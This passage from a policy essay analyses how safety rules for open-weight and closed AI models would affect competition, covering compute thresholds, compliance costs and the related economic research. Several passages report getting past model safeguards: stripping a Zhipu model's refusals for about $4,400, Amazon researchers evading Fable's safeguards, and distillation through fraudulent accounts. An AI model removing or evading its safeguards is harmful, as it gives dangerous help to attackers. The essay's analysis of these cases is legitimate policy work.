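Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, objected that Amodei's measures would undermine what makes open models good. Customers like open models partly because no one else can monitor their use or take the models away. In June, the government's order against Anthropic cut off all Fable 5 users for eighteen days. It could not have cut off a company running Kimi on its own servers. Hackers benefit from the same independence, so a rule that dealt with them by giving the developer control over each copy would also take that independence away from customers.

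Whether an open model could pass depends on what the test requires, including how it treats a model whose safeguards can be removed. The House investigators cite a model from the Chinese company Zhipu whose refusal rate fell from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent after someone spent an estimated $4,400 removing its safeguards.

| What the test requires | Closed model with a dangerous ability | Open model with the same ability | Open model without it |
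|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests as released | Can pass | Can pass | Passes |
| Users can't get dangerous help, even by altering or tricking the model | Can pass if its safeguards hold | Fails | Passes |
| The developer can monitor use and withdraw the model | Can pass | Fails | Fails |

Testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests would be worthless for open models, since Zhipu's would have done well on such a test. Requiring developers to monitor how their models are used and withdraw them if necessary would be too strict, because no open-weight developer could comply, even with a harmless model. That requirement would protect closed developers from competition without making anyone safer.

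Amodei seems to want the test in the middle row. He wrote that testing should establish whether open models pose a greater risk, and that nobody should decide this beforehand. An open-weight developer could pass such a test only if the model never had the dangerous ability, because users can remove any safeguard added afterward. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open models safer. Leaving out an ability may be feasible for biological weapons, which require specialized knowledge. It looks much harder for hacking, because a model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding flaws in it.

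Even a fair test would therefore affect open and closed developers very unequally. According to the House investigators, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Under the middle test, Zhipu could not have published its model, but Anthropic could have sold an equally capable one with safeguards, as it did with Fable 5. Closed developers would then have the market for models with the most dangerous abilities to themselves. This would happen even if nobody had designed the test to favor them, because a developer can repair a closed model's safeguards but not those of a downloaded copy.

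The test would be unfair if examiners assumed that closed models' safeguards work. Amazon's researchers got around Fable's in June, and a thief who stole a closed model's weights could strip its safeguards as Zhipu's users can. Examiners would have to try as hard to trick closed models as to alter open ones, and they would also have to check the developer's security.

Amodei's condition that testing be global also affects competition. An American law could stop Amazon from publishing a successor to Ergo, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing a successor to Kimi in China, where Americans could still download it. Without China's agreement, the rule would mainly burden American developers of open models, much as the FDA's rules burdened American vape makers while Chinese importers ignored them.

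### What the letter's signers sell

By August more than 200 companies and groups had signed the letter. That month's version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open models lower costs, prevent a few providers from controlling the technology and let outside researchers find flaws. The signatories admit that modified copies are "difficult to trace or reverse," but say defenders need models as capable as those of attackers.

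Many of the signers earn more when models are cheap. Suppose a customer has $1 million to spend on AI. At the closed price of $10 in the earlier example, the customer buys 100 billion tokens, and $400,000 of the money pays for computing. At an open price of $5, the customer buys 200 billion tokens, and $800,000 pays for computing. The sellers of chips and datacenter space receive twice as much from the same budget. The signers include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell chips; Dell, which sells servers; and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power.

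This gain depends on customers using more AI as it gets cheaper. If the customer bought only 100 billion tokens at the lower price, the sellers of computing would earn the same $400,000 and the customer would keep the savings. Closed developers also buy enormous numbers of chips, and would have less to spend if open models reduced their income. Nvidia has a simpler reason to disagree with Amodei, who wants to stop it from selling its best chips to China.

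Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own shares in startups that pay for AI, so cheaper models make their holdings more valuable. Some signers were also saving money by using Chinese models. DoorDash signed, and so did Coinbase, whose chief executive had publicly recommended Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to the technology news site Slashdot. SpaceX, which also signed, was buying Cursor, the coding tool with a model built on Kimi.

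The letter's details suit these interests. The signers asked the government to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power, which several of them sell. They also defended distillation, which gives any developer that is behind a cheap way to learn from a stronger model. They described it as a widely used technique, a defense Willison found surprising, but accepted legal action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models."

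The signers also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." That standard is sensible for harms that someone can stop or repair, such as fraud, but makes little sense for a model that could help start a pandemic. Thousands of people would have copies by the time anyone had demonstrated the harm. A company that wants to publish or host weights would prefer this standard whether or not it was safe.

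Microsoft has changed its position most. Its 2023 licensing plan would probably have stopped developers from releasing the weights of the most capable models, at a time when its AI business depended heavily on OpenAI's closed models. In both 2023 and 2026, Microsoft took the position that suited what it sold. Other signers had less to gain. Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI supported open software or open models long before Kimi existed. The June shutdown also strengthened the signers' argument about dependence on a few providers, regardless of who profits from it.

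### The House chairs' report

Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in the company's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. In November, however, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, called for narrower limits on Chinese models. Their committees' report (2026) compared these models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers had bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it.

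The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want a standard for tracing a model's origin, penalties for illicit distillation, and a program to build American open-weight models. They asked President Trump to give American developers of such models access to federal computing power and to have government agencies buy their products.

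The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace the model in most other uses almost immediately. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The Cursor case supports the chairs' argument better, since a customer can't assess a supplier's model without knowing where it came from.

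Only some of the report's evidence supports its recommendations. Independent researchers found that certain Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, which is a good reason to keep those models out of power grids and federal systems. The chairs also cite attacks on South Korean banks by someone using a DeepSeek model, but a rule for American contractors would not have hindered that attacker. Amodei objected to a ban for the same reason.

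The chairs write that one can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. But their example, Zhipu's model, was five months behind. That is within the lag of four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute had already estimated for open models in July, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The example came from an American frontier developer that presumably competes with Zhipu, though the government's standards institute, NIST, agreed that Zhipu's model was the most capable open model for cyber tasks so far.

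American developers of open models would benefit most from the recommendations, because they would get customers, computing power and relief from their strongest competitors. They include Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, which published Ergo's weights eleven days after the report came out. But Ergo is about three months behind Kimi, so a contractor that had to give up Kimi might buy access to Claude or GPT instead. Closed developers would gain those customers and protection against distillation, but would also face American open competitors with federal support. Small contractors might lose, since tracing every model in their software would cost them more per contract than it would a large firm.

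The administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The purpose was to discourage use of the models without restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure might win customers for American developers, but it would not make any model safer or keep hackers from using one.

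### Where safety and profit lead to the same rule

A general ban on American companies using Chinese models would serve commercial interests much more clearly than safety. The security reason for keeping those models out of federal systems and infrastructure would hold even if no American company sold an alternative.

Chip controls are harder to judge. Amodei's argument for them is about military power, and it would apply even if China never published another model. They wouldn't affect non-Chinese open developers, so they don't fit a plan to suppress open models in general. But the strongest open competitors are Chinese, and slowing their training would help Anthropic in every country, whereas a ban would help it only in the United States. The controls could therefore help Anthropic more than the ban Amodei rejected.

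With distillation, the security and commercial motives for restriction are almost impossible to separate. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In September three US security agencies said that six leading Chinese developers had run such campaigns, probably with their government's knowledge. Each copied ability could strengthen a foreign state and also cost Anthropic sales. The scope of a rule would be better evidence of its motive than the arguments for it. Measures against fraudulent accounts and industrial-scale copying fit both motives. A rule that stopped ordinary paying customers from training small, specialized models on the answers they had bought would do little for national security and would mostly protect the seller.

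The same difficulty applies to anything that lengthens closed models' lead over open ones. If the lead grew from three months to six, software makers would have three more months to fix flaws before anyone could download a model that finds them. The closed developer in the earlier example would also have three more months to charge $10 instead of $7.

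## Whether frontier AI rules would keep rivals out

Whether the frontier AI rules would keep competitors out depends on whom they cover, how much compliance costs, and how that cost compares with a new developer's other expenses.

### Where each threshold falls

All the main proposals use a compute threshold, a cut-off in the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Most add a company-size test, so a small developer with a large model is exempt from the heaviest duties.

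| Rule | Training computation | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, costing over $100 million | No test |
| SB 53, strictest duties | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue last year |
| RAISE Act as amended, strictest duties | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue last year |
| FRONTIER Act, bottom tier | Over 10²⁶ | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
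| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Over 10²⁵, or the Commission's decision | No test |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

New York originally defined a large developer by its computing, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended act uses California's revenue test. California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, according to the National Law Review, so a rich company can't avoid the rules by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

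The FRONTIER Act's middle tier reaches smaller companies than its figures suggest, because the figures are three-year totals. A company could qualify with about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending. A startup funded by investors might qualify long before its revenue reached SB 53's threshold of $500 million a year. Scott Franklin's claim that the bill spares startups, reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), is true of most startups but not of one trying to catch up with OpenAI. The bottom tier has no revenue or spending test, but it requires only a public report on each new model and notice of serious safety incidents.

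Developers rarely disclose how much computation they use to train models, so any count of covered companies is an estimate. Epoch AI found 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, on a list that seems to end in mid-2025, and could not rule out that another 22 also reached that level. The 33 models came from twelve developers, including Google, Huawei and the oil company Aramco. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

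The leaders have trained much larger models since then. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, almost certainly pass 10²⁶ and every money test by now, and Amazon and Microsoft probably do. SB 53, RAISE and the top tier of the FRONTIER Act therefore reach roughly the same five to seven American companies, and perhaps a few Chinese ones, as SB 1047 would have. Anthropic's framework would cover perhaps ten companies, and the EU's threshold at least a dozen. The EU's number is growing fastest. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

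### Paperwork against chips

Few published estimates exist of what frontier rules cost. The best-known European figures are for a lighter duty, running a quality-management system for high-risk AI. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without such a system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Testing a frontier model for help with biological weapons and paying an outside evaluator must cost far more. The table below therefore uses three assumed costs, the largest several hundred times the European maintenance figure.

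| Developer's yearly AI spending | Compliance costs $1 million | $10 million | $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $333 million (bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier) | 0.3% | 3% | 15% |
| $1 billion (Anthropic's spending test) | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| $3.3 billion (bottom of the very large tier) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| $20 billion (a hypothetical leader) | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.25% |

As the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts, the same $10 million compliance cost would weigh more heavily on a smaller rival. As a share of spending, it would be 60 times larger for the smallest developer in the table than for the leader. But to match the leader's budget, that developer would also need another $19.7 billion a year, nearly 2,000 times the cost of compliance.

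Even a single training run costs much more than the paperwork. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. Training one with 10²⁵ operations costs $14 million. The $10 million equals only 7 percent of the cost of the larger run, but most of the cost of the smaller one. A rule set at 10²⁵ operations therefore needs a money test more than one set at 10²⁶ does. Tobacco regulation had a different effect because an FDA application could cost a vape shop more than all its other expenses.

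Compliance costs can still decide whether a company enters the market when they are a small share of its spending. Suppose investors would put $1 billion over three years into a startup with a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10.5 billion. Their expected gain is $50 million. Compliance at $10 million a year reduces that gain to $20 million, but at $20 million a year they expect to lose $10 million and would not invest. Any fixed cost will stop some project this close to breaking even. A 6 percent rise in chip prices would have stopped this one too, and chip prices move by more than that.

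### Delay and fines

The table leaves out the cost of delay, which is probably higher than the cost of paperwork. A developer spending $333 million a year spends about $28 million a month whether or not it can sell its newest model. A two-month wait for permission would cost it $56 million, more than five times the $10 million in paperwork. The leader would lose more money, but it has older models to sell while it waits.

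SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act don't normally make companies wait to release a model. The informal federal reviews of 2026 did make companies wait, including OpenAI with GPT-5.6. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to stop only if the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. A 45-day stop would cost the smaller developer about $42 million, and that developer might have no other product.

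Fines set in dollars also weigh more on small companies. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failures such as not publishing a safety framework. A developer with $17 million in yearly revenue could owe all of it after 17 days of a single violation. Officials might never impose the maximum on a startup, but its investors and lawyers would have to plan for it.

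### How the thresholds could move

As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations will cover more companies, because more of them can afford that much computation. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation and stay below the threshold. That would help small competitors, but it could also leave a dangerous model outside the law, which would give legislators a good reason to lower the threshold.

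The laws prepare for this in different ways. California's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents this review partly as a way to keep the law from gradually covering more companies than intended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York gave its financial regulator broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. A small developer could therefore rely on its exemption, but the government would need a new act of Congress to deal with a dangerous model trained on 10²⁵ operations.

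Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may eventually need less computation, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make more sense. It wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. Anthropic would gain if a review brought smaller competitors under the rules, but its framework also keeps the money test, which it would adjust for inflation. Without a money test, a capability threshold would bring in small companies quickly.

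The House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. If read broadly, this could make a startup a frontier developer for adapting another company's large open-weight model, even if the startup's own training cost very little. The bottom tier's duties would not ruin such a company, but the bill should say whether they apply.

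Companies can also respond by staying small. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports a worry that developers will stop just short of 10²⁶ operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. If compliance costs $10 million a year and a company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar it earns, crossing the revenue threshold pays off only once revenue reaches $525 million. A company growing by half every year would pass through that range in a few weeks, so it would have little reason to slow down. A company that had stopped growing might well stay at $499 million, but it would pose little threat to the leaders.

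### What happened under European privacy law

The closest precedent that researchers have measured is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services before and after the law took effect.

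One week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for European visitors had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the concentration of the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. If three companies have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the index is 3,800. If the smallest loses 5 points to the largest, the index rises to 4,150, an increase of 9 percent. The rise in vendor concentration came mostly from services that used personal data, and from Google and Facebook gaining share.

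By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to about where they started. The effect lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. The study counted how many websites used each vendor, not what they paid, so it can't show whether the large vendors earned more.

The privacy law applied to companies of every size, but SB 53's strictest duties do not, so the most direct reason to expect the same result is missing. However, the small vendors lost business because their customers, the websites, dropped them. A bank choosing an AI model may likewise prefer a developer with a published safety framework and an outside audit, even if the law doesn't require them of smaller developers. Small AI developers could then face much the same cost as if the law had covered them, though they could choose which audits were worth paying for.

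The precedent probably overstates the risk in one respect, because giving up a cheaper AI model may double a company's costs, while a website can remove a small advertising vendor in an afternoon with little effect.

### What the formal models assume

Economists and computer scientists have begun to model AI regulation mathematically, and their results on competition differ mainly because they begin from different assumptions.

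Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Safety vs. Performance* that concern about safety can make it easier for new companies to enter a market. In their model, two companies train on data, and each decides how to divide its data between labels for performance and labels for safety. The established company suffers a scandal if its model falls short of a strict safety standard. The newcomer faces a looser standard because the public and regulators watch it less closely. The established company must therefore give up more performance, so the newcomer can match its performance with less data.

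The advantage grows with the size of the established company:

data the newcomer needs = constant × (established company's data)^c

While the established company's dataset is small, c is 1, so if that company has 16 times as much data, a newcomer also needs 16 times as much. As the dataset grows, c falls to 0.75 for settings that resemble language models, and the newcomer then needs only eight times as much for the same sixteenfold increase. Eventually c reaches zero and more data no longer adds protection, so even an established company with unlimited data can still lose to a newcomer with a finite amount.

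The newcomer's advantage depends on the gap between its safety standard and the established company's. In a version of the model where the newcomer also has to meet a standard and the established company has unlimited data, halving the gap multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8 if the gap is wide and by about 15 if it is narrower. If the standards are equal, the advantage disappears. These results suggest that laws like SB 53, which set stricter requirements for large companies, help newcomers, and that a capability test applied equally to all companies does not.

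The shutdown of Fable 5 fits these assumptions, since weaker models that could do the same things stayed on sale. But the mathematical model treats data as the only barrier to entry, even though chips cost far more. In it, the newcomer can also win by being less safe, which is good for competition but is what a safety law is meant to prevent.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) includes a compliance cost but no competitor. A developer chooses how open to make its model, and pays a fixed penalty if the model doesn't meet the regulator's definition of openness. The penalty is the same for developers of any size. If it is $10 million, a developer that expects to earn $500 million more from a closed model pays it, while one that expects to earn only $5 million more opens its model. Consistent with this, Qiu and colleagues found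 that whether a higher penalty or a stricter definition of openness changes the developer's choice depends on the strength of the original model.

An exemption for open-source models lets small developers avoid a cost that large ones can easily afford. The EU's exemption does not cover open-source models with systemic risk, so it does not help developers near the frontier.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does include a competitor, but the rule it examines requires openness, not safety tests. In the paper, an established developer sells its model to a business that adapts it for customers. The business gets better at adapting the model with use, which makes it reluctant to switch when a rival appears. A developer that expects the business to stay may charge a low fee at first so that the business gains this experience.

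A rule that forces the developer to publish everything can disrupt this plan. The published material also makes the rival's model easier to adapt, so the developer expects to lose the business and raises its fee while it still can. The rival enters the market, but the business may use less AI in the meantime, and this early loss can outweigh the later gain. The loss can disappear if the business can carry its experience over to the new model. SB 53 makes companies publish safety plans, which do little to help anyone adapt a model, so the result applies more to proposals for compulsory openness than to any of the laws in the table.

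In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing businesses. The developer may spend too little on safety because the businesses collect part of the benefit. A minimum safety rule raises its spending, but a very strict one lowers its profits and may drive it out of the market. Because the model has only one developer, it can't show whether a small developer would leave before a large one. It also deals with everyday errors such as bad legal advice, not catastrophes.

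None of the four papers has a main model that combines a fixed compliance cost, an exemption for small companies and a choice about whether to enter the market. A model would need all three to test the claim that safety laws protect OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Rules that require approval

The burden on newcomers would be heavier if developers needed permission in advance. Under *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal modeled on aircraft certification, for example, a company would have to give the regulator its technical details, timetable, security measures and a forecast of the model's abilities before training a large model. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on requirements and an experiment to test each one. After training, the company would run the experiments, and it could release the model only once the regulator had checked the results.

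An established developer can base its forecast on models it has already trained. A new developer has little to base a forecast on, so a careful regulator might reasonably ask it for more evidence. The new developer may also have rented chips for a fixed three-month period and have to pay for them even if the authorization comes late. *Certified Safe* lists keeping such overhead low as one of the five main challenges for its scheme, and calls for agencies and companies to study how to reduce it before approval begins. It also calls for a better way than computation to filter out safe models, and for strong security at the regulator, which would hold every applicant's trade secrets.

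Developers of open-weight models may be unable to comply with some rules, however much they spend. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that SB 1047 posed this problem because developers can't control downloaded copies. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as a major change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The assessment takes time and money but doesn't prevent an open developer from publishing the weights.

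### How to write a rule that newcomers can survive

Some of the proposals already include provisions that would limit these effects. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duty, continuous assessment by a licensed evaluator, for very large developers. It also requires a safety framework to cover all of a company's frontier models, so the leaders' existing models get no exemption like the one that protected old cigarette brands. But once the act had been in force for a year, a company that grew into the large tier would have only 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor. Today's leaders wrote their frameworks over several years. Giving companies more time when they first enter the tier would do the public little harm if they still had to report accidents.

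Anthropic's framework would increase fines with a company's worldwide revenue, which avoids the problem of a $1 million daily fine. It also suggests that developers pay evaluators through a common fund. If each developer contributed in proportion to its AI spending, much as cigarette makers pay the FDA in proportion to market share, evaluations would take the same share of a small developer's AI budget as of a leading developer's. The fund would also make evaluators less dependent on any one customer.

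The framework would also require an agency to hold AI models of equal ability to the same standard. This would protect newcomers from officials who favor a well-connected competitor, but it would also rule out the looser standard that helps newcomers in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model.

Exempting small developers is the simplest way to protect competition, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, which is the case that matters most. Newsom raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047. The government could instead test every model with dangerous abilities and pay for the tests when the developer is small. If each developer's tests cost $10 million, testing ten new developers a year would cost $100 million, a tenth of the property damage that the FRONTIER Act counts as a catastrophe.
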